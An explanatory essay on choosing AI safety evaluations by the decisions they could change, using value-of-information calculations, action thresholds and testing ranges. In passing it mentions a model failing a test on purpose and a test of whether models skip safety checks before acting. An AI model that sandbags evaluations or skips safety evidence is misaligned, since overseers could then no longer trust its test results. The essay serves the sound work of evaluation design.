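# Choosing AI Evaluations by the Decisions They Could Change

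## What does it mean to choose AI tests by the decisions they could change?

An evaluation of an AI model, or test for short, is a structured attempt to find out what the model can do or tends to do. Some tests are exams that a computer marks. Others have the model try to break into a practice computer network, or count how many volunteers finish a laboratory task with the model as an assistant. AI developers run many of these tests, and government institutes and independent organisations run others. A safety test's risk domain is the kind of harm it covers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation.

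Testing takes expert time, money and access to unreleased models, so nobody can run every possible test. One principle for choosing among tests is to favour those whose results are most likely to change what somebody does, such as whether they release a model, add a protection or write a rule. This property is called decision relevance, the degree to which a test's possible results would lead someone to act differently. The principle can count against even a rigorous, expensive and interesting test, because such a test may not change any decision.

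### Capabilities, tendencies and thresholds

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get a good performance out of it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example from computer security, in which the model receives a program with a flaw and passes if it uses the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. If the same flaw appeared in the model's training data, a pass is not evidence that the model can find new flaws, because it may only be repeating a known attack.

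Tests of tendencies measure what a model does when it has a choice. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), for example, casts the model as the person responsible for launching a system and sets out the stakes: points for a successful launch, a penalty if the system fails afterwards, and zero for a delay or cancellation. The model is offered a safety report and told roughly what percentage of such reports find problems. It must answer "inspect" or "skip" and give a few sentences of reasoning. Any model that can follow the instructions can choose to inspect, so the test measures whether it will. A capability result matters most to a developer worried about malicious users, since the user supplies the bad intention, while a tendency result matters most where the model acts with little supervision.

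A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator has said safeguards or decisions should change. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a model, such as filters on its output, limits on who may use it, and stronger security around the model. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a named action, usually adding safeguards, if a model reaches a named threshold.

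Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). His tripwire, or threshold, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model reaches it must offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which amount to the model itself) where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. Both conditions are necessary because users can get around a model's refusals with trick prompts (jailbreaks), and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model,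 or even keep it, until it can.

Karnofsky thought such a commitment could suit people who disagree about how soon the danger will come, since those who expect it late or never are agreeing to little more than running tests. The commitment also gives testers a target, because they have to find out whether a model is close to the level at which the developer has promised to lock it up. A score of 70 per cent on a virology quiz has no consequence in itself.

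### What testing uses up

Every test uses resources, which *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) lists as compute, time and human involvement. The amounts vary widely, from a quiz that can run overnight to the slowest tests, which put people in laboratories for weeks.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a slow trial. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The participants then worked on five tasks that together imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models and one of whose researchers helped run the trial, it cost $1.9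 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. By the same account, LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions for AI models, cost more, at $2.9 million. The main obstacle to the trial was a shortage of talent rather than money, especially of people who can run an operation of that size. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, similarly warns that such studies are hard to execute well and can take months to plan and run.

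Outside testers also get little time with a model. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, as METR observes, and their work has to fit within that period. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Yet *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the paper, testers with three weeks or less can catch obvious vulnerabilities with existing tools but usually cannot design a new test, adapt an old one or re-run one that failed. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments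 to take a significant amount of time, according to Anthropic's documentation, which the blogger miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

Outside evaluators began to get deeper access to AI companies in late 2026, though only a few people got it and for limited purposes. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October six METR employees received access to Anthropic's systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk staff. In November OpenAI agreed to let a team of six from Apollo work inside the company for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Earlier that year, outside researchers investigating a security incident at OpenAI had a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't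 look independent at all* (2026). Evaluators can also lose access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute would not get the two companies' new models to test. With so few people and so little time, a team that spends a week on one question has to leave out another.

### Three questions for a proposed test

Of any proposed test one can ask which decision is open, which result would change it, and who would act on that result.

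Suppose a developer runs a filter that blocks answers about dangerous pathogens, and has decided to keep it on every future model regardless of test results. Someone then proposes a new virology quiz for the next model. The filter will stay on whether the model scores high or low, so the quiz can't change the developer's decision, even if it is accurate and well made.

Now suppose the developer has not decided whether to publish the model's weights for anyone to download or to offer the model only through its own servers, where the filter works. It agrees in advance to publish if novices who use the unfiltered model do no better at laboratory tasks than novices with a search engine, and to keep the weights private if they do clearly better. The developer's choice now depends on the result of a trial with novices, and publishing the weights could not be undone.

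Decision theorists quantify the difference between the quiz and the trial as "value of information". A test's relevance depends on the developer's situation as well as the test itself. The virology quiz would be worth running for a different developer that has no filter and would build one after a high score.

Naming the open decision can be hard, because releasing a model is only the most visible one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a form for recording the decision, who makes it, its purpose, and how serious and how reversible a mistake would be. Its worked example, about a firm called RobotCorp, starts with whether to deploy a product and ends with the earlier decision of whether the head of product development should keep funding the safety controls and the evidence that a later deployment decision would need. A test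 too weak to settle whether to deploy the product might well settle whether to keep funding that work.

Testers should write down which result would change the decision before the test begins. Gekker and colleagues want experts to argue about a threshold while they design the test, because a dispute does far more damage once the scores are in. By then, some of the people involved have a launch date to protect. If testers cannot name any result that would change the plan, the test probably won't help them decide.

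Someone must also have the authority and the means to act on a test's result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examines five months of one firm's work with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. Findings arrived every two weeks, and the firm changed its live system three times. The paper argues formally that evaluation has value only through repairs that depend on it. Repairs seem to have been scarcer than findings at this firm, though it may simply have grouped many repairs into a few large releases. Safeguards against dangerous capabilities can take a long time to build. METR points out that filters against weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months. A developer that starts work only after a test shows danger will therefore have no safeguard ready.

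### Working backwards from the decision

Gekker and colleagues at the company Pattern Labs turn these questions into a procedure. The designer starts with the decision, describes the threat that bears on it, identifies the capabilities that would make the threat real, and only then sets a threshold and writes the test.

The running example is an official who must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and who fears that it could help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official cares about the coming year and about one jurisdiction, so if that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, no test needs a nuclear scenario. Suppose the worry is about insiders, people whom the infrastructure already employs. Then the tests can skip general programming skill, which insiders already have, and the ability to scout a network from outside. Insiders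 may lack the skill to move from one machine to the next within the network while still running malicious code. The system therefore reaches the threshold if, one time in ten, it writes code that makes this move and does damage, such as wiping a server. The designers can run the test against the security products that the local infrastructure uses.

Skipping these steps can make scores misleading. Several teams have measured hacking ability with puzzles from CSAW, a student-friendly security competition, but some of its puzzles test general computer science and have little to do with attacks. A high score could therefore alarm an official for no reason. The backwards method also has a weakness, because a test suite that fits one official's worry about insiders will miss an outsider. The authors accept that nobody can list every threat beforehand, and advise designers to revise the list as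 they go. Their advice comes from practice in cybersecurity, and they say it still lacks experimental validation.

All this assumes that a decision is waiting for the test. The AI researcher Richard Ngo is more sceptical. He worries that people often build safety evaluations because something must be done and an evaluation is something, and he judges proposals by four criteria:

- Scientists can measure the thing rigorously. This favours what one can study in a laboratory over, say, a model's effect on the economy. It also favours simple designs, since each arbitrary choice gives the designer another way to reach a preferred result.
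- The test gives a signal across scales. A single pass mark is informative only during the short period in which models are crossing it.
- The capability is clearly worrying. Hacking and deception qualify. The automation of AI research, in his view, worries only people who already believe that AI threatens human survival.
- The test motivates a useful response.

The last of these matters most for choosing tests. Ngo sees safety evaluations as a way to create clear points at which people will act together. If the designer does not know what action a result should trigger, working that out is often more valuable than building the test, and often nobody else will do it. Ngo also expects model releases, demonstrations and alarming incidents to move people more than evaluations do, unless the designer has a specific reason to think otherwise.

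Ngo offered these as concerns rather than firm conclusions, and he still favours work on evaluations. Some of his criteria conflict. A response needs a threshold at which to begin, but a graded scale has none, which is one reason to set some tests below the threshold and watch a model approach it. Whether a capability worries the public matters a good deal if the aim is to persuade, but much less if the decision-maker is already worried. A risk may also lack a planned response only because nobody has looked at it yet, and requiring a planned response before testing would then keep it untested.

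*From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by data scientists from several universities and companies such as Netflix and Spotify, proposes a looser standard, in which each evaluation should have a clear role in decision-making but need not determine whether a model launches. A test on one debugging task can help developers fix a weakness in a coding assistant. Whether the weakness should also block the launch depends on how often users run into it and how much harm it does. The paper also defends experiments that will not lead to a launch whatever the result, such as some run at Netflix, because an experiment has learning value if it changes a relevant belief or informs a later action.

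Their subject is product quality, and companies run many product experiments. A trial that occupies four people for a year should do more than inform a belief. But choosing what to repair or test next is also a decision, and a dangerous-capability test that bears on that choice legitimately passes the three questions. A broad enough definition of "role", though, would include every test. Chou and colleagues disagreed among themselves about how to control the growing number of evaluations. Some concentrated on the infrastructure for running large numbers of them, while others wanted to measure how closely each one connects to the organisation's main goals.

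## How is the value of a test result calculated?

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) gives a method for calculating how much a test is worth to a business decision. For example, a buyer may have to decide whether to accept a delivery of parts without knowing how many are defective. The buyer can pay to inspect a sample first. To value the inspection before paying for it, the buyer lists the possible results, finds the best choice after each one, and averages the consequences, weighted by how likely each result is.

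In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the decision analyst Ronald Howard described a firm that is bidding for a contract without knowing its rivals' lowest bid. He considered how much the firm should pay a clairvoyant to reveal it. That amount is the most the firm should pay anyone else for the same information, because no other source can be more accurate than a clairvoyant who is always right.

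The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. "Expected" means averaged over the possibilities, each weighted by its probability.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has a finished model and can release it with either standard or strong safeguards. The developer estimates that the model is dangerous with probability p = 0.10. If the model is dangerous and is released with standard safeguards, the developer loses L = 100. Strong safeguards prevent that loss but cost C = 10 whether or not the model is dangerous. L and C must be in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

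Without a test, the developer expects to lose p × L = 0.10 × 100 = 10 with standard safeguards. With strong safeguards it loses 10 for certain. The two choices are equally good, because p lies exactly at the action threshold, the probability of danger at which the better choice switches from one action to another. The switch comes where p × L equals C, so:

action threshold = C / L = 10 / 100 = 0.10

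Below 10 per cent the developer should use standard safeguards, and above 10 per cent strong ones. This action threshold differs from a capability threshold because it depends on what the safeguards cost. If strong safeguards became ten times cheaper, the action threshold would fall to 1 per cent even though the model had not changed.

Now suppose a test gives a positive result for 90 per cent of dangerous models and a negative result for 80 per cent of safe ones. The calculation is easiest if we imagine 1,000 models like this one.

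1. About 100 of the 1,000 are dangerous. The test flags 90 of them and misses 10.
2. The other 900 are safe. The test clears 720 of them and wrongly flags 180.
3. Altogether 270 results are positive, or 27 per cent.
4. After a positive result the probability of danger is 90 / 270, or 33 per cent. Standard safeguards would now mean an expected loss of 33.3, so the developer pays 10 for strong ones.
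5. After a negative result the probability of danger is 10 / 730, or 1.4 per cent. The expected loss with standard safeguards is only 1.4, so the developer uses those.
6. Before seeing the result, the developer therefore expects to lose (0.27 × 10) + (0.73 × 1.37) = 2.7 + 1.0 = 3.7.

The test cuts the expected loss from 10 to 3.7, so it is worth 6.3. This figure is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which is the value of a fallible test before subtracting its cost. The developer gains 4.3 by running the test if it costs 2, but should decide without it if it costs 7.

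If the developer knew for certain whether the model was dangerous, it would pay 10 for strong safeguards in the one case in ten where the model is dangerous and lose nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of 1. Without that knowledge, its expected loss is 10. The difference, 10 − 1 = 9, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), and no test can be worth more. Raiffa and Schlaifer advised starting with this ceiling because it is easy to calculate and rules out some tests at once. Here, the developer can refuse any test that costs more than 9 without knowing how accurate it is.

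The real test is worth 2.7 less than the clairvoyant. False alarms account for 1.8 of this, because in 18 per cent of cases the developer spends 10 on protecting a safe model. Missed dangers account for the other 0.9, because in 1 per cent of cases the developer loses 100 when it could have spent 10 on protection. Any follow-up test could therefore add at most 2.7.

The general formulas have the same structure. Write loss(a, θ) for the loss from action a when the truth is θ, write z for a test result, and let E stand for an expected value. Then:

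EVPI = min E[loss(a, θ)] − E[min loss(a, θ)]

EVSI = min E[loss(a, θ)] − E[min E[loss(a, θ) | z]]

Each "min" means choosing the action with the smallest loss. Both formulas start with the loss from the best choice made without knowing the truth or the test result. EVPI subtracts the average loss when the decision-maker knows the truth before choosing, and EVSI subtracts the average loss when they know only the result z. Textbooks usually write these formulas with gains and "max" instead.

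Subtracting the cost of the test at the end is valid only if that cost adds to the other losses without changing them. If a test delayed the release by three months, and so changed how much harm the model could do, the calculation would also have to account for that change.

### Good's theorem

The philosopher A. J. Ayer posed a puzzle about evidence. Someone betting on a horse could use the probability of a win given only that the champion jockey is riding, or the probability given everything known about the race. If each is correct for its own evidence, why should the bettor prefer the second? In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good answered by proving that free information never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off on average. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that others had reached similar results earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note,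 Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and Leonard Savage in 1954.

The worked example shows how the proof runs. Each entry below multiplies the probability of a result by the expected loss after it.

| Action | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safeguards | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Strong safeguards | 2.7 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| Better action for each result | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.7 |

Without the test, the developer must choose one action for both columns, and it loses 10 whichever it chooses. With the test, it can choose the smaller number in each column. The sum of the smallest numbers in each column is never more than the smallest row total, however many actions and results there are. The two are equal when one action is best after every result, and then the test is worth nothing. This is why a virology quiz has no value to a developer that will keep its pathogen filter whatever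 the score.

The theorem is about averages, so a free test can still lead to a large loss in a particular case. In the example, there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is dangerous and passes the test. If that happens, a developer that would otherwise have chosen strong safeguards loses 100 because it trusted the test.

Test results are also often less definite than "positive" or "negative". After reading a transcript, a tester may think it somewhat more likely that the model failed on purpose. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that Good's result still holds for such uncertain evidence, provided that the person revises their beliefs using a rule developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

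Other assumptions matter more. Good's decision-maker revises probabilities correctly and always picks the action with the best expected outcome. Looking at the evidence must also leave everything else unchanged. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first read a free summary that names the villain. The summary would spoil the novel, so the reader sensibly refuses it. In another of his cases, a reliable predictor has put money in two boxes based on whether she expected the player to look out of the window, and the player does better not to look.

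Tests of AI models can break the same condition. To find out whether a model can plan an attack, testers may have to produce a usable plan, which somebody could steal. A developer that expects a certain test may train its model to pass it, so the decision to test changes the model. The calculation should subtract these effects from the test's value, and a test with large enough side effects could have a negative value even if it were free to run.

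### What makes a test valuable

The value of a test depends on how uncertain the decision-maker is beforehand, what is at stake, how good the test is, and which actions are available.

A developer that is certain its model is safe, or certain that it is dangerous, gains nothing from a test because no result could change its mind. A test helps an unsure developer only if the doubt is about which side of the action threshold the model falls on, so the test's value shrinks as p moves away from C / L in either direction. For this reason, Raiffa and Schlaifer insisted that a decision about whether to take a single sample always depends critically on the prior, the probability held before seeing any result. In their view, decision-makers had an unavoidable responsibility to state a prior, however much they might wish for more evidence.

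Raising the stakes can increase a test's value or eliminate it. If the harm and the cost of safeguards both grow tenfold, the value of the test also grows tenfold, from 6.3 to 63. If only the harm grows, from 100 to 1,000, the action threshold falls to 1 per cent. A negative result leaves the probability of danger at 1.4 per cent, which is still above the threshold, so the developer uses strong safeguards after either result and the test is worth nothing. A perfect test would still be worth 9, because nine times in ten the developer could safely skip the safeguards. When the harm is severe, a test must be very good at ruling out danger to justify relaxing a precaution.

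Test quality has two parts, the share of dangerous models that the test flags and the share of safe models that it clears. When the prior sits exactly at the action threshold, they combine in a simple formula:

EVSI = EVPI × (share flagged + share cleared − 1)

In the example, this gives 9 × (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 6.3. A coin toss flags half of the dangerous models and clears half of the safe ones, so it scores zero. Raising either share by ten percentage points adds 0.9. Away from the threshold, the two kinds of error count differently, so a test that works well for one developer may work badly for another. David Blackwell's theorem gives the strict condition under which one test is at least as good as another for everybody.

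Finally, a test has value only if the developer still has a choice to make. If the developer has already committed to standard safeguards, its expected loss is 10 with or without the test, so the value of the test is zero, and so is the value of consulting the clairvoyant.

Adding an available action can also reduce a test's value. Suppose engineers devise partial safeguards that cost 2 and prevent four-fifths of the harm. Without a test, these safeguards reduce the expected loss to 2 + (0.10 × 20) = 4. With the test, the developer would keep the partial safeguards after a positive result and switch to the standard ones after a negative result, for an expected loss of 3.3. The test's value falls from 6.3 to about 0.7, even though the developer is better off. A developer may sometimes do more good by spending testing money on a better safeguard.

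The calculation covers only the actions on the list. Raiffa and Schlaifer left the list to the decision-maker's intuition because they thought searching for the best of all possible actions was hopeless. A surprising result may lead someone to think of an action nobody had listed, and the EVSI does not include this option value.

### Where the inputs come from

The example supplies p, L and both error rates, but real developers have to estimate them. People disagree widely about the probability and severity of a catastrophe that has never happened. The share of dangerous models that a test would flag may be even harder to estimate, because measuring it directly would require models already known to be dangerous.

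More data does not always settle such disagreements. Raiffa and Schlaifer compare three people with different priors about how often some process succeeds, and their formulas also apply to a model attempting a hacking task. The first person thinks every success rate is equally likely. The second thinks the rate is almost certainly very close to 0 or 100 per cent. The third puts a 49 per cent probability on exactly 0, the same on exactly 100 per cent, and spreads the remaining 2 per cent evenly in between. If the model succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts, all three expect it to succeed about half the time in future. If it fails all 100, they expect success rates of roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 4 in a million, respectively.

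When a model fails every attempt at a dangerous-capability test, the conclusion therefore still depends a good deal on prior opinion. For a severe enough harm, the difference between 1 in 100 and 4 in a million would decide whether to add safeguards. A tester can't avoid this problem by claiming to have no opinion. Treating all success rates as equally likely means treating some values of "attempts needed per success" as more likely than others, even though both measures describe the same ability. Raiffa and Schlaifer concluded that no prior is simply neutral.

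One reply is to use ranges instead of single estimates. Suppose experts agree on everything in the worked example except the harm, which they put anywhere between 50 and 200. The test is worth 1.8 at the low end, 6.3 at a harm of 100 and 5.3 at the high end. If it costs 1, all of them should want to run it, even if they still disagree about the harm. Someone who puts the harm above 730 will see no value in the test, because they would insist on strong safeguards even after a negative result. If some of the people involved hold that view, discussing the harm will be more useful than discussing the test.

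Ranges of probabilities are safer for checking whether a conclusion holds when people disagree than for choosing an action. In 2016 the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele examined whether free evidence can be bad for someone who holds a range and never settles on one probability. Under some rules for choosing with a range, such a person may prefer not to see the evidence, so Good's guarantee no longer holds.

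Raiffa and Schlaifer offer two further ways to make estimates more reliable. First, decision-makers can imagine a result and work out what they ought to believe after it. If a developer that put the danger at 10 per cent finds it absurd to believe 33 per cent after a positive result, it needs to revise its prior or its error rates. Second, decision-makers can estimate only the differences between actions. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's example, a shop deciding how much stock to order can ignore costs that are the same for every order size. Likewise, a developer needs to estimate only how much harm the strong safeguards would prevent, rather than how much harm AI might do.

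### Several tests at once

Testers rarely run only one test, and the values of different tests cannot simply be added together. Two tests worth 6.3 each cannot be worth 12.6 together, because the maximum is 9. Suppose the developer runs two equally good tests whose mistakes are independent among models of the same kind. After one positive and one negative result, the probability of danger is about 6 per cent, so the developer uses standard safeguards unless both results are positive. The two tests together are worth 6.9, only 0.6 more than one test.

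A second test can add even less if it shares a flaw with the first. If both draw their questions from material in the model's training data, memorised answers may raise both scores. A second test that repeats every error of the first adds nothing, even if the agreement between them looks impressive.

Tests can also be worth more together than apart. In the earlier case where the harm is 1,000, a single test is worthless because one negative result leaves the chance of danger at 1.4 per cent, above the 1 per cent action threshold. Two negative results from independent tests lower it to about 0.2 per cent, so the developer can use standard safeguards, and the pair is worth about 4.8. Somebody who valued each test separately would reject both. The calculation should therefore cover programmes of tests as well as single tests, though the number of possible combinations grows quickly and testers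 seldom know how much the tests' errors overlap.

### Decision-makers who do not follow the formula

The EVSI of 6.3 depends on the developer acting on the result. If the developer had planned to use standard safeguards and its managers overrule half of all positive results at random, the value falls to about 3.2. If they overrule all of them, it falls to zero. An outside funder should therefore base the calculation on how the developer is likely to behave, even if that behaviour is foolish.

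Some decision-makers have a principled reason not to use the formula. A regulator might try to make the worst possible outcome as mild as it can, regardless of how likely that outcome is. Since a negative result from an imperfect test can't rule out danger, this regulator will require strong safeguards whatever the result, and only a perfect test would have any value to it.

Caution alone does not conflict with the theory. Raiffa and Schlaifer measure outcomes in utility, a scale of how much the decision-maker cares about them, which need not be proportional to money. If a loss of 100 would bankrupt a company, the company can count that loss as 300 and repeat the calculation. Raiffa and Schlaifer also accepted that sensible people often settle for a good enough option, and they recommended formal analysis only for the parts of a problem where the decision-maker thinks it will be worthwhile.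 For many proposed tests, a rough check of whether any result would change the plan may be enough.

### When information does harm

Good's theorem concerns one decision-maker whose options stay the same. The value of information can change when several people respond to the same news. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) demonstrates this with a community that lives on corn. Everyone has the same tastes and beliefs, and each person owns claims to 200 units of next year's corn if the year is good and 80 if it is bad. A person who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell their claim to bad-year corn, which will soon be worthless, and buy another 133 units of good-year corn. If everybody learns it at once, prices change but nobody eats any differently. Hirshleifer wrote that "information is of value only if it can affect action," so the community should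 pay nothing for the forecast.

Private motives can also lead people to produce too much information. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure his horse will win might expect to gain $90 by betting on it. That is less than the race costs, but several equally confident owners could split the cost and run it. The amount a company will spend on a test is therefore a poor measure of the test's value to everyone else.

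A public forecast can leave people worse off when they own different things. Suppose one farmer's land does well in wet years and another's does well in dry years. Before the season, they can agree to share their harvests, which protects both from ruin. If a reliable forecast arrives before they agree, the farmer who expects a good harvest has no reason to share. Hirshleifer concluded that people who dislike risk would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

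The conclusion depends on timing and on what people can do with the news. A forecast that arrives after the farmers have made a binding agreement does not undo it, and one that arrives before planting may help them choose better crops. The economics paper *The Two Faces of Information* models how public information helps people protect themselves by reacting to shocks but also prevents them from sharing risks with one another. When sharing is the better protection, even free and accurate public information leaves society worse off.

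Something similar could happen among AI developers. While none of them knows whose model will reach a capability threshold first, they might all accept an if-then commitment to add expensive safeguards to any model that reaches it. Once a published test shows that one company's model is about to do so, that company has a reason to reject the commitment and its rivals have a reason to insist on it. Developers can avoid this problem by agreeing on the response before they run the test.

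## Why is a test worth most when a model may be near a threshold?

The test in the worked example is worth 6.3 because the developer starts with a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, which is exactly the action threshold. This prior probability, p, will differ for other models. To see which models are worth testing, we can vary p and keep the other numbers fixed: an unprotected dangerous model causes a loss of 100, strong safeguards cause a loss of 10, and the test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and clears 80 per cent of safe ones.

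### The testing range

A developer that runs the test and acts on the result has two expected losses:

- It pays 10 for strong safeguards after every positive result. Positive results come from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones, so their probability is 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.7p. The expected cost is ten times that, or 2 + 7p.
- It loses 100 whenever a dangerous model passes the test. The probability of that is 0.1p, so the expected loss is 10p.

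Together these come to 2 + 17p. Without the test, the developer would choose standard safeguards below the action threshold and expect to lose 100p. Above the threshold it would pay 10 for strong ones. The EVSI, or value of this fallible test before its cost, is the difference:

below the action threshold: EVSI = 100p − (2 + 17p) = 83p − 2

above the action threshold: EVSI = 10 − (2 + 17p) = 8 − 17p

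Both formulas give 6.3 at p = 0.10. The first falls to zero at p = 2/83, or about 2.4 per cent, and the second at p = 8/17, or about 47 per cent. These two points bound the testing range, the prior probabilities of danger at which this test could change the decision. Outside the range the formulas give negative numbers, which measure how much the developer would lose by acting on a test result it should ignore. The developer can ignore the result, so the test's value there is zero.

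| Chance of danger before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 5% | 19% | 0.7% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 33% | 1.4% | 6.3 |
| 20% | 53% | 3.0% | 4.6 |
| 40% | 75% | 7.7% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 87% | 16% | 0 |

In the 1 per cent row, the developer would be right to do nothing after a positive result, even though the test is fairly good. Out of 1,000 such models, 10 are dangerous and the test flags 9 of them, but it also flags 198 of the 990 safe ones. Only 9 of the 207 positive results are correct, so the chance of danger after a positive result is 4.3 per cent, still well below 10. A developer that finds doing nothing unacceptable probably doesn't believe its own inputs. It may think that danger is likelier than 1 per cent, or that the harm is worse than 100.

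If the chance of danger before the test is 60 per cent, the result also leaves the decision unchanged. A negative result lowers that chance to 16 per cent, which still justifies strong safeguards.

If the test costs 1, the developer should run it only where its value exceeds 1, and the range shrinks to between 3.6 and 41 per cent.

The test's value rises steeply up to the action threshold and falls slowly beyond it. The test is worth 2.2 at half the threshold and 4.6 at twice the threshold. This is because a developer planning standard safeguards can avoid a loss of 100 by learning of a danger, while one planning strong safeguards can save at most 10 by learning that they are unnecessary.

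### What widens or moves the range

At the lower end of the range, a positive result multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, which only just raises the probability to the action threshold. At the upper end, a negative result divides the odds by 0.8 / 0.1, or 8, which only just lowers the probability to the threshold.

A tester who wants to examine models that are probably safe should therefore work on reducing false alarms. If the test flagged 2 per cent of safe models instead of 20, the lower end of the range would fall from 2.4 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. The upper end would rise only from 47 per cent to 52.

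A larger harm lowers the whole range. With a harm of 1,000 instead of 100, it runs from about 0.2 to 7.5 per cent. A model with a 10 per cent chance of danger now lies above the range, which is why the test became worthless in the earlier case with the larger harm. For very severe harms, an imperfect test is most useful on models that already look fairly safe. More worrying models should be given strong safeguards without waiting for a test result.

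There may be more than one action threshold. If the developer can also use the partial safeguards from the earlier example, which cost 2 and prevent four-fifths of the harm, it should switch from standard to partial safeguards at 2.5 per cent and from partial to strong ones at 40 per cent. The test is then worth 1.4 at 2.5 per cent, 0.7 at 10 per cent, and 3.4 at 40 per cent. Testing was worth most at 10 per cent when the developer had two choices, but the third choice makes that one of the worst places to test. Testers should therefore find out which safeguards a developer has available before deciding which of its models are near a threshold.

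### Doctors' two thresholds

This method comes from medicine. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1980), Pauker and Kassirer considered a doctor who suspects a disease and can withhold treatment, treat at once, or order a test and base the decision on the result. They derived two probabilities of disease that divide these choices. The doctor should withhold treatment if the patient's probability is below the "testing threshold", treat if it is above the "test-treatment threshold", and test only if it is in between.

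In the worked example, with a test that costs 1, the action threshold of 10 per cent lies between the testing threshold of 3.6 per cent and the test-treatment threshold of 41 per cent. Medical writers often express the action threshold as H / (B + H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Strong safeguards cost 10, which is their net harm (H) for a safe model. For a dangerous model they also prevent a loss of 100, so their net benefit (B) is 90. The formula therefore gives 10 / 100, or 10 per cent, as before.

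Suppose a doctor treats any patient whose chance of heart disease is above 50 per cent. If an exercise test would put a patient's chance at 98 per cent after an abnormal result and 76 per cent after a normal one, the test is no use to the doctor, who would treat the patient either way.

Pauker and Kassirer set their thresholds using the risks of the test as well as its reliability. A biopsy that sometimes injures people is worth doing over a narrower range of disease probabilities than a blood test of equal accuracy. The risks of testing an AI model also narrow the range in which the test is worth running, just as a fee would.

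Doctors have an advantage over AI developers because they can often look up how common a disease is among people of a given age and how often a test misses it. A developer can calculate the ends of the range to one decimal place but may not know, even to within a factor of ten, where its own model lies.

### What counts as "near"

The testing range is a range of probabilities that a model has crossed a capability threshold. That probability depends on both the model's estimated ability and how well people understand the model, so having a score close to the threshold isn't enough to decide which models to test first.

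Suppose experts score a capability on a scale where 100 is the threshold above which a model is dangerous. One model is a slightly modified version of a familiar one. The experts' best guess is 90, with a standard deviation of 5, so they think it about 95 per cent likely that the true figure is between 80 and 100. A second model comes from a new training method, and the experts have had little time with it. Their best guess is 70, but with a standard deviation of 20.

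If the errors follow a bell curve, the familiar model has a 2.3 per cent chance of being over the threshold. That is just below the testing range, so testing it is worth nothing. The best guess for the unfamiliar model is three times as far from the threshold, but its chance of being over is 6.7 per cent, and testing it is worth about 3.5. A tester who picked the model whose best guess was closer to the threshold would therefore test the familiar model when the unfamiliar one was the better choice.

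Whether to test depends partly on which side of the threshold the best guess falls. If it is above 100, even slightly, the chance of danger is more than 50 per cent, which is above the range where testing is worthwhile. In this example, the developer should add the strong safeguards to such a model without paying for a test, however uncertain the estimate, because the safeguards are cheap compared with the harm.

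Someone could abuse this argument by claiming to be uncertain about every model, which would make them all "near" and every test worthwhile. To guard against this, experts can write down their best guess and a range before each test, then check later how often the results fell inside the range. Experts exaggerated their uncertainty if the results almost always land close to their best guess. If results often land far outside the range, the experts were too confident and probably skipped tests they should have run.

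### Placing tests along a scale of danger

So far the tester has had one model and one test. In practice, developers keep releasing more capable models, and testers have to decide in advance which levels of danger to build tests for. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically.

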